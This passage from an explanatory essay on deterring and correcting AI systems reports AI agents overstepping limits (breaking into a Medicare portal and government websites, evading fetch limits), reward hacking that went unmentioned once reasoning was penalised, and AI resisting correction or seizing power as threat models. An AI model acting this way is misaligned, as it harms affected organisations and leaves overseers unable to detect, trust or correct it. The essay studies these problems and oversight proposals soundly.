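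Unlike punishment, retraining changes a model's weights directly, so it doesn't depend on fear or remorse. Prison can change a thief's values only through the thief's own experience, and many thieves come out unchanged. After retraining, the developer can test the new version in the same situation thousands of times and count how often it repeats the offence, which a court can't do with a thief. Copies of one model can share the same flaws, but the developer can also correct every copy at once.

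But correction works only if the developer notices the fault, knows what to teach instead and still controls the weights. A company cannot recall a model that outsiders have downloaded, or retrain one that has copied itself to computers the company doesn't control. So the ease of correcting today's models is no reason to worry less about a model that could prevent its own correction.

### Fines in the European Union

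According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million.

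Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could save €200 million by skipping a month of safety checks. Its largest possible fine is €600 million, so by Becker's condition the fine deters it only if the chance of receiving the full amount exceeds one in three. If skipping the checks would help the company win a market worth €5 billion, even a fine it was sure to receive would not deter it, although the Commission could still keep the model out of Europe.

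The first cases are only beginning. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found the companies' voluntary submissions insufficient and asked for more documents, including on security and outside evaluation. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that these could begin that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

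The companies may also be exempt. The Act does not cover research, and legal experts doubt that it applies here, because both companies were testing their models when the attacks happened. Bloomberg's sources thought that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the exemption holds, a company would face no fine under the Act for such an attack, however likely it was to be detected. That gap would matter because a model in testing may lack safeguards that the company adds before release.

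### How long it took to notice

The Australian Medicare breach involved a model of this kind. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or other personal information.

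OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. The company found it while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). OpenAI then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and used an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

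The next month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described more cases of misconduct by Claude, of four kinds. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and considered these cases much less severe than the attacks it had disclosed in July.

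In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) also mentions a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

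Slow detection weakens containment more than it weakens deterrence. A fine that arrives a year after an offence can still make a company more careful. Containment has to stop an action before it does harm, and the agent had long since finished by the time OpenAI documented the Medicare breach. Anthropic has tried to remove this delay. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic classifier that checks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works only if the classifier recognises the attempt.

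In the Medicare case, the victim learned of the break-in from the company whose agent had committed it. A burgled shopkeeper has good reason to call the police, but a company that reports what it finds in its own logs may be fined. Suppose the penalty for a reported incident is €10 million, and outsiders discover 5% of the incidents that companies conceal. A company that cares only about money will stay quiet unless the penalty for concealment is more than €200 million. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish many of their failures, so they must have had some reason besides the expected fine, perhaps concern about safety or fear of a worse scandal later. But regulators who depend on such reports know only about the failures that companies look for and decide to disclose.

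These agents were trying to finish tasks that people had given them, and do not seem to have wanted anything for themselves. They treated a locked door as one more obstacle, whereas a person who has internalised a norm against trespassing would usually take it as a reason to stop. In Becker's terms, the gain $g$ was completing the task, and the model's own aversion to breaking in, $c$, was too small to outweigh it.

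The July attacks also don't look like the work of an agent that had learned only "don't get caught". In a September assessment, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of them or coordinate with other agents. It had kept working on its assigned exercises, and in some cases it had tried to stop the task. These findings are mildly encouraging about honesty but less so about value transmission, since Anthropic had wanted a model that would not attack real organisations.

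### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Those cases lacked an incentive to conceal, but training can create one. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. One common form is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score through a shortcut that does not accomplish the task. For instance, a model might make a program pass its tests by copying the expected answers into it.

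*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

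An overseer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silently. If shortcuts increased by 26%, in line with the telltale features, the model would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently, so the number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled.

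The penalty probably caused the silence about hacking, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning. But this was one small run that was not part of any model Google released, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

The result resembles Alexander's story of a child who steals biscuits. Her parent punishes her whenever she admits it but rarely notices the missing biscuits, so she learns to stop admitting it. Google's model was trained in a similar way, since mentioning a shortcut was likely to lower its score and taking one without mentioning it could still raise it.

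However, a child who has learned "don't get caught" has a belief about being watched and a plan to avoid it, so she will probably take more biscuits when her parents are out. Training can produce silence without any such plan, because it makes unpenalised outputs more common. The model may have stopped writing certain words but otherwise behave as before. We cannot tell from Google's figures whether this happened or the model was deliberately concealing something, which would be a worse sign about what it would do if nobody could check on it.

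For the overseer, though, the immediate harm is the same. When a model takes shortcuts without mentioning them, the overseer is less likely to detect the next offence, so a badly aimed sanction makes later ones less effective. Google gave the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Parents make a similar choice when they decide not to punish a child for confessing. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

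### Language models in public goods games

A few researchers have had language models play versions of the public goods game, in which people usually contribute less over time unless they can punish free riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds together. In each round, every copy chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group whose members could not. It then received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in its group's pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

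Players in the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to spend on one another. Each token spent on reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. If all seven players joined this group, contributed everything and spent nothing on sanctions, each would end the round with 52 tokens. A lone free rider would get about 67 and leave the others with about 47. If each of the six contributors then spent one token on punishment, the free rider would drop to about 49, less than the 52 it would have earned by contributing. Enforcement therefore took only one token from each contributor, provided that all six took part and the free rider had not joined the group without sanctions.

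The table compares some of the models with people who had played an earlier version of the game.

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishment tokens per reward token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 |
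| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama and GPT-4o, which don't reason at length before answering, nearly always joined the group with sanctions but hardly ever punished anyone. Llama still contributed slightly more than people did. The models trained to reason at length were less cooperative. The least cooperative, o1-mini, usually avoided the group with sanctions, and in 69% of its choices it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less. Becker's calculating offender would play roughly this way, although o1-mini's results varied a great deal.

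Punishing more did not raise the models' earnings. GPT-4o, which never punished, earned the most, about 48 tokens per round. The high-reasoning version of o3-mini leaned towards punishment more than any other model and earned 37, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment often left human groups poorer too.

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. It is also unclear how the models interpreted the game. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments took home real money, while a language model has no use for the game's tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the models no goal, so a model that contributed nothing may have been greedy or may have treated the game as a textbook problem with a correct answer.

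*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the cooperative models too. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 in a ten-round game with the payoffs Herrmann and colleagues had used in 16 cities. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, whereas people's decline. Making the last round explicit did not lead the models to hold back either. Teo concludes that they recall a strategy suited to the general type of game and do not revise it as they watch the others play. If so, their steady contributions look more like recall than like keeping to a norm despite temptation.

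Punishment also worked badly in these groups. When Teo's models could punish one another, they contributed slightly less than before and directed more of the punishment at the larger contributors. This resembles the antisocial punishment in Athens and Muscat, but these are small models, and revenge probably doesn't explain their behaviour because they barely react to one another.

More capable models seem to focus more on their own payoffs. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) used three games about cooperation and three about punishment, and Teo cites it as further evidence that models trained to reason free-ride more. Teo also describes a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games. Their cooperation varied 48-fold, and it collapsed in the last round of games with a known end, when other players could no longer retaliate. But little was at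 stake, so the result is weak evidence about larger temptations.

### The King Lear problem

In Shakespeare's play, King Lear gives up his throne and divides the kingdom according to how much each of his three daughters says she loves him. Two of them flatter him and receive half each. The third, who loves him but refuses to flatter him, gets nothing. Once the first two have power, they strip him of his remaining followers and leave him outside in a storm.

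In the essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a difficulty he names after King Lear. People can observe how an AI behaves while they have power over it, but they need to know how it would behave if it had power over them, and good conduct in the first situation is weak evidence about the second. Karnofsky separates this from the problem of an AI that only pretends to behave well, since even an AI that really is well behaved under human control might act differently once it no longer is.

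The formula for Brazilian mayors with clean records shows why more testing may not be enough. Suppose developers think a new model is equally likely to be trustworthy or to be waiting for a chance to seize power. If each test has a 1% chance of exposing a waiting model, 100 clean tests raise the chance that the model is trustworthy from 50% to about 73%, and 500 raise it to more than 99%. If the tests never expose a waiting model, the chance is still 50% after a million clean tests. A model that is sincere now but would change with power has no plan to expose, so it would pass every test too. Models also sometimes act differently when they believe someone is observing them, which makes a clean record harder to interpret.

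Karnofsky's comparison can be taken too far, because people often hand over power on the basis of conduct under supervision. A shop assistant who is honest with the till becomes the manager, and most managers do not steal from the shop. Developers could likewise give an AI slightly more freedom at each stage and stop if its conduct got worse. This should catch problems that grow gradually with power. But the shop manager still answers to the owner and the police, so the promotion doesn't test what the manager would do without them. If developers extended an AI's freedom until nobody could sanction it, one step would put it beyond sanction, and no earlier stage would have shown how it would behave after that.

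Even so, AI models today can provide evidence that people cannot. Human honesty is hard to interpret because nearly everyone has something to lose by getting caught. The models have no wages or reputation to protect, and they seldom face a penalty that could deter them during a task. When a model refuses to help with a fraud, fear is an unlikely explanation, so its refusal may be better evidence of what training has instilled than a cashier's would be. In the formula for the village shop, $d$ may already be near one for these models, which would let researchers estimate $p$ without taking down a camera. The estimate would apply only to temptations like those tested, and a later model trained differently would need a new one.

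Bad conduct is easier to interpret than good conduct. If a model breaks into a government website to finish a report, its aversion to breaking in can be too weak, and greater power would give it no obvious reason to become more scrupulous. Developers can use such failures to correct the model if they find them. Good conduct under the same conditions is welcome, but no current model has had to turn down the chance to take control of a country, knowing that nobody could take it back.

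## Proposals for a learner too powerful to punish

If an AI became strong enough to ignore courts, police and its own developer, people would need another reason to expect good treatment from it. Some writers hope AI systems will find law or trade too useful to give up. Others propose setting many AI systems against one another, or trying to give each one motives that people can trust.

### Sharing laws with stronger neighbours

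Robin Hanson, whose ideas prompted Grace's model of law as a coalition, thinks people worry too much about whether future robots will share their values. He argues that someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where they could earn a living without much fear of theft or violence, rather than choose one by its answers to a survey of values. He thinks people should likewise want robots to be capable and law-abiding. Once robots far surpass people, people will have few skills to sell, so the choice will be more like picking a country to retire in, where they will mainly need neighbours who respect property. Hanson expects a robot economy to be so rich that people could live comfortably on what they own.

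In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson argues that peace between distant nations depends on their ability to make commitments and monitor one another, and owes little to empathy or similarity. Chalmers had predicted disaster if a powerful AI had the wrong values, even if it were merely indifferent to people. Hanson answers that foreigners with different values also grow rich and strong, and that everyone else mostly gains from it. He admits that some creatures lose badly from economic change, as most horses did when cars replaced them and they could no longer earn their keep. But horses had no savings, and he thinks modest savings and secure property rights would protect people.

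Robots that no human could punish would need a reason to keep those rights secure. Hanson expects robots to need law to settle disputes among themselves, and he wants people to make it hard for them to exclude humans from that law. He recommends that humans and robots use the same institutions and live among each other, so that many alliances include both. The economist Guive Assadi, quoted on the blog RNWY, thinks AIs that own property would protect property law for the reason Grace gave, the fear of being robbed next.

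A small model shows when that fear would be enough. Let $h$ be the share of all wealth that people own, and suppose the AIs could seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. An AI with wealth $W$ would then have $W/(1-h)$. If the seizure also creates a chance $r$ that this AI later loses everything in the same way, joining in pays only when

$$\frac{1-r}{1-h} > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad r < h.$$

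If people own half of everything, the theft is profitable unless it gives each AI at least a 50% chance ($r$) of being a later victim. If people own 1%, a 1% chance is enough to deter the AIs. Being relatively poor would therefore make people safer. But $r$ could be close to zero if the AIs saw robbing humans as the kind of special case Grace warned about. Hanson's advice to mix the two groups is meant to keep $r$ high, but nobody knows whether it would work between beings as different as humans and AIs.

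People would also have to set up these shared institutions while they still had the power to insist on them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence. It points out that one earlier prediction has already turned out wrong, namely that society would reject autonomous agents until someone found a credible way to make them safe.

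### Training AI to obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose training AIs to obey the law, whereas Hanson relies on AIs finding it useful. They want AI agents to refuse illegal orders from their owners, at least when obeying would violate central parts of criminal, constitutional or tort law. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and apply Becker's formula on their behalf, breaking the law whenever the owner would benefit and probably get away with it.

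O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man," who cares only about what the law might do to him. Hart described people who instead take an "internal point of view" and accept a legal rule as a guide to their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues think developers can make an AI act as if it held this attitude, though they don't claim an AI can truly hold it. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. Current models can read statutes in ordinary language, so a developer could try to teach a general motive to obey. The developer would also avoid choosing a morality for everyone, because elected legislatures have already written the rules.

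The proposal matters most in government. Suppose a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff acted on a forged note, and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about coups. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to help, but AI henchmen would not. Law-following AI would preserve this dependence on other people, which limited even absolute rulers.

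Current law is not ready for AI agents designed to follow it. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, concedes that the law imposes duties only on persons, so an AI currently has no legal duty to obey it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal borrows from the law on human agents and employees, which assumes that they have their own duty to obey the law whatever their employer wants. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around the rules against market manipulation. More than forty scholars discussed the research agenda at a meeting in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

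Better laws would still leave the problem of value transmission. An AI that can't be punished will obey the law only if its training gave it a motive to. Laws are easier to write down and test than a whole morality, but a learner can know a rule perfectly without caring about it. An AI might also gain power legally, by buying up industries and lobbying for new legislation, until people could no longer overrule it. O'Keefe and colleagues mostly discuss less powerful agents, about as good as human experts at computer work. Courts can still fine the owner of such an agent, and regulators can demand evidence that it obeys the law before anyone uses it.

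### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider an AI that has its own goals, can plan, and would have some chance of defeating humanity. They argue that threats of punishment would barely affect it, because it already expects its owner to switch it off or reprogram it. In their example, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

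Their solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. In the new version of the game, each honest trade earns each side 3, and trading continues until one side attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack would have earned it.

This total counts a trade ten years from now as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but with a high enough discount no number of trades is enough. If one unit at the next trade is worth $\delta$ units now, an endless series of trades is worth

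$$\frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which exceeds 5,000 only when $\delta$ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the whole series is worth 3,000, so attacking pays better even if trade could last forever. With one trade a day, the threshold works out at a discount of about 20% a year. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within a year might discount the future much more heavily than that.

Even in Salib and Goldstein's version, war remains possible, since each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AIs, because making that sacrifice would signal that people mean to cooperate.

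The rights would also restore deterrence, because an AI with money can lose it. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would base the penalty on how much a violation helped the AI become ungovernable, since it might cause no immediate harm. They would also deny AIs any right to reproduce or keep their activities private. The earlier warning that an AI with its own money would have conflicts of interest still applies.

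Trade can protect people only while they have something to sell, and Noosphere89 feared that they soon would not. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour should still pay a slower accountant $300, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers, because human labor doesn't use up chips. But people do use energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let them starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage, just as horses could still pull carts after the car arrived but no longer earned enough to cover their feed.

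People could also make attacks less attractive. An off switch with a 50% chance of stopping an attack would cut its expected value from 5,000 to 2,500, so trade would become worth more than attacking after 834 rounds instead of 1,667. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt AIs far more than people. Their proposals may widen the range of AIs that people can bargain with and penalise, but they would not restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses and needed nothing from anyone. Salib and Goldstein say that granting or withholding rights would make no difference in that case.

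### If small errors in values are fatal

Yudkowsky expects people to face an AI too powerful to punish, so he thinks its values would have to be almost exactly right. Otherwise, he has written, the future "will contain almost nothing of worth". If an AI had every human value except a dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience, repeated forever. He reasons that two sets of values can recommend the same actions in everyday life but lead to very different worlds when something extremely powerful pursues them to the limit.

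Leaving out a value can do far more damage than giving it slightly the wrong weight. Suppose the value of a life is the amount of food in it multiplied by the amount of friendship, and an AI has 100 units of effort to divide between them. An even split gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. An AI that slightly overvalues food and splits its effort 60 to 40 achieves 2,400, or 96% of the best result. An AI that leaves out friendship achieves zero. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly omissions. Grace has objected that although a face without a nose hardly looks human, image generators trained on faces almost never leave out the nose.

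The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, reports Grace's objection and then asks what Yudkowsky's argument implies about people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would gladly spend their lives in a machine that gave them wonderful but unreal experiences. Yudkowsky counts that outcome among the ways to lose everything of value. Some utilitarians want to maximise happiness, while others want only to minimise suffering. The two groups may live very similar lives, but with unlimited power the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Most people also favour themselves and their families. If slightly wrong values would make an all-powerful AI disastrous, then most humans would also be disastrous with that much power.

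Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that people would come to agree if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doesn't believe most people would make terrible rulers, and thinks many would do far better than an AI with some arbitrary goal. But human society never depended on everyone having the same values. Checks and balances let people live together without finding out what each would do as dictator of the universe. Carlsmith therefore thinks the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power. The enforcement argument reaches much the same conclusion, but starts from the claim that upbringing is imperfect. Carlsmith's argument would hold even if every child learned exactly what its parents taught, because parents have different values.

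### Many AIs instead of one

Carlsmith warns that the obvious response, preventing any single AI from dominating, may not be enough. He imagines one AI that wants only staples, another that wants only thumbtacks, and so on. They might fight or make deals with one another, but people with nothing to offer and no means of defence would be left out of the deals. If good values are as narrow a target as Yudkowsky believes, more AIs with badly aimed values would hardly improve the chance that one of them cared about people. Carlsmith concludes that those with good values need enough power of their own to protect what they care about, though they don't need to rule.

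A commenter on the essay objected that this reasoning might apply too broadly. If powerful newcomers with different values always made a person worse off, ordinary population growth would too, because every birth slightly reduces everyone else's share of power. The commenter doubted that life would be better for anyone with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion, and was also sceptical that 8 billion AIs, each on average nine times as powerful as a human, would make things worse. But the commenter accepted that the outcome could be very bad if the AIs were warlike, lived apart from human culture or naturally sided with one another against people.

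In the commenter's example, the AIs would hold 90% of all power. If they split evenly over a dispute, with 45% on each side, people's 10% would decide it, so both sides would have a reason to treat people well. But if AIs with 60% of all power agreed to rob people, nobody could stop them. People can lose relative power without being hurt, as happens when the population grows, but human newcomers arrive as babies, grow up among the people already here and have never united against them. Copies of a few AI models might unite much more easily.

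### Obedience that tolerates mistakes

In a later essay, Carlsmith reviews the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He finds it plausible that current methods produce AIs with strange motives, and accepts that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong long-term goals could leave a nearly worthless world. But he thinks developers can avoid building an AI whose long-term goals have to be exactly right. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people could safely leave in charge of everything, with no way to correct it. Carlsmith wants developers to aim for something closer to a "corrigible" AI, which follows instructions and lets people shut it down or change its values. He notes that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, which he would also like to avoid.

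A corrigible AI can have more flaws and still be safe, because its safety depends mainly on which actions it refuses. A person with a strict rule against lying will not lie today, even to avoid telling five lies later. An AI with a similar rule against seizing power could refuse to do so without agreeing with people about what the distant future should look like. It could have many odd motives, as long as it rejected the dangerous options it actually encountered. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier that is reliable enough for practical use even though specially designed pictures can fool it. He also complains that pessimists treat bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier.

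Much of Carlsmith's account fits the expanded Becker condition. The AI's ambition, or what it hopes to gain from power, corresponds to $g$, its aversion to seizing power to $c$, and its wish to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt to the expected penalty $ps$. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for the AI, so even a little ambition would be enough. He hopes developers can limit an AI's opportunities so that, for systems of intermediate ability, the aversion and the risk of failure outweigh the ambition.

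The main difficulty is that a capable AI may find a route to power that its rules don't cover. If it will not lie, for example, it may look for an honest way to take power. Suppose training gives an AI an independent 99% chance of rejecting each route. It has about a 90% chance of rejecting all of them if there are ten, but only about a 0.004% chance if there are a thousand. The number of routes therefore matters as much as the AI's motives, and closing routes is a form of enforcement. There is more room for error in making an AI safely obedient than in giving it unchecked power, but some of that room disappears when people can no longer limit what the AI can do.

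Carlsmith also acknowledges that his argument offers no extra protection against an AI that fakes good behaviour in training. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to turn down chances to gain power. If developers have to rely on such AIs, he wants them to use the AIs' work to reach a safer arrangement quickly. He was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this, and said he was speaking only for himself.

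### Building in a desire for approval

Developers might instead copy Approval Reward, the drive that Byrnes thinks makes people proud to follow norms. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he also uses it to explain why people accept correction. Most people who learn that someone hates their way of helping will try another way. They are also fairly comfortable with their values changing over the years if the people they admire would approve. An AI that wanted only some future outcome would resist such changes, because an AI with different goals would be less likely to achieve it.

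Whether future AI will have anything like this drive depends on how developers build it. Byrnes considers three possibilities.

- Language models learn by imitating people, so they already show some of the behaviour he associates with Approval Reward. Pessimists say that this is fake or will break down as the models improve. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AGI.
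- AI that learns mainly from rewards would lack the drive unless programmers deliberately included it. They don't yet know how, and it might work differently in a machine that doesn't grow up with a human body in a human society.
- An AI that maximised a fixed measure of value could not have the drive at all, as far as Byrnes can tell.

He expects the second kind. But language models have advanced so much since he wrote this in 2025 that the first may matter more than he thought.

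Byrnes is unsure whether an AI would be safe even if it had this drive. One reader worried that such an AI might alter itself or trick people to get more approval. Byrnes replied that he too has strong concerns that Approval Reward would not work in AGI, though he has no proof that it can't. Another reader described replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character they chose, then becoming noticeably more selfish and feeling almost nothing when loved ones died. This is only an anecdote, but an AI that could rewrite its own program could change its imagined judges far more thoroughly.

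Byrnes's view also creates a problem for Hanson. Byrnes expects 99% of people but 0% of future AGIs to want to follow and enforce norms for their own sake. Law among such AIs would have to survive even though every enforcer would break it for a large enough gain. Byrnes thinks it is hopeless for people to invent rules that strong. He thinks superintelligent AIs might manage it among themselves, perhaps by merging into a single successor, but people could not join that arrangement.

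### Keeping the AI correctable

Some developers have a more modest plan to keep AI under human control until they can reliably give it good values. Anthropic has published a constitution describing the character it hopes its model Claude will have. The company asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the current period of AI development, higher even than to its broader ethical judgement. Anthropic's reason is that imperfect training could give a model harmful values without the model realising it, and people need to be able to notice and correct the mistake. Claude may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape.

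Microsoft took a similar position in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The company had not yet used the draft in training.

These policies are a kind of insurance. Let $b$ be the chance that a model has bad values, $L$ the loss that oversight would prevent if it does, and $k$ the loss from making a good model defer to people who are sometimes wrong. Oversight is worth having when

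$$bL > (1-b)k.$$

If $b$ is 2%, $L$ is 1,000 and $k$ is 10, oversight prevents an expected loss of 20 and causes one of about 10. If better training reduced $b$ to 0.5%, oversight would prevent an expected loss of only 5, and people would do better to let the model follow its own judgement. But $L$ could be the loss of everything, and then oversight would be worth having even if bad values were very unlikely.

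Oversight could stop working long before it stops being worthwhile. It requires people to notice failures in time, and OpenAI took weeks to document its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal. The overseers must also be trustworthy, since a perfectly obedient AI would carry out harmful orders too, so it matters whether an AI can refuse an order without resisting correction. Once an AI can prevent its own shutdown, people can shut it down only if it lets them. Its willingness to do so would then be one more value that its developers had tried to teach, with no sanction behind it. Accepting shutdown is a much narrower lesson than all of human morality, so it may be easier to teach and to test, but the King Lear problem still applies to it.

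Anthropic says in its constitution that it expects to give AI systems more autonomy as trust in them grows, but it treats granting them high-stakes power that people cannot take back as a much bigger step. Until people grant such power, they can still correct a mistake about an AI's values if they find it and the AI has not already taken that power for itself.
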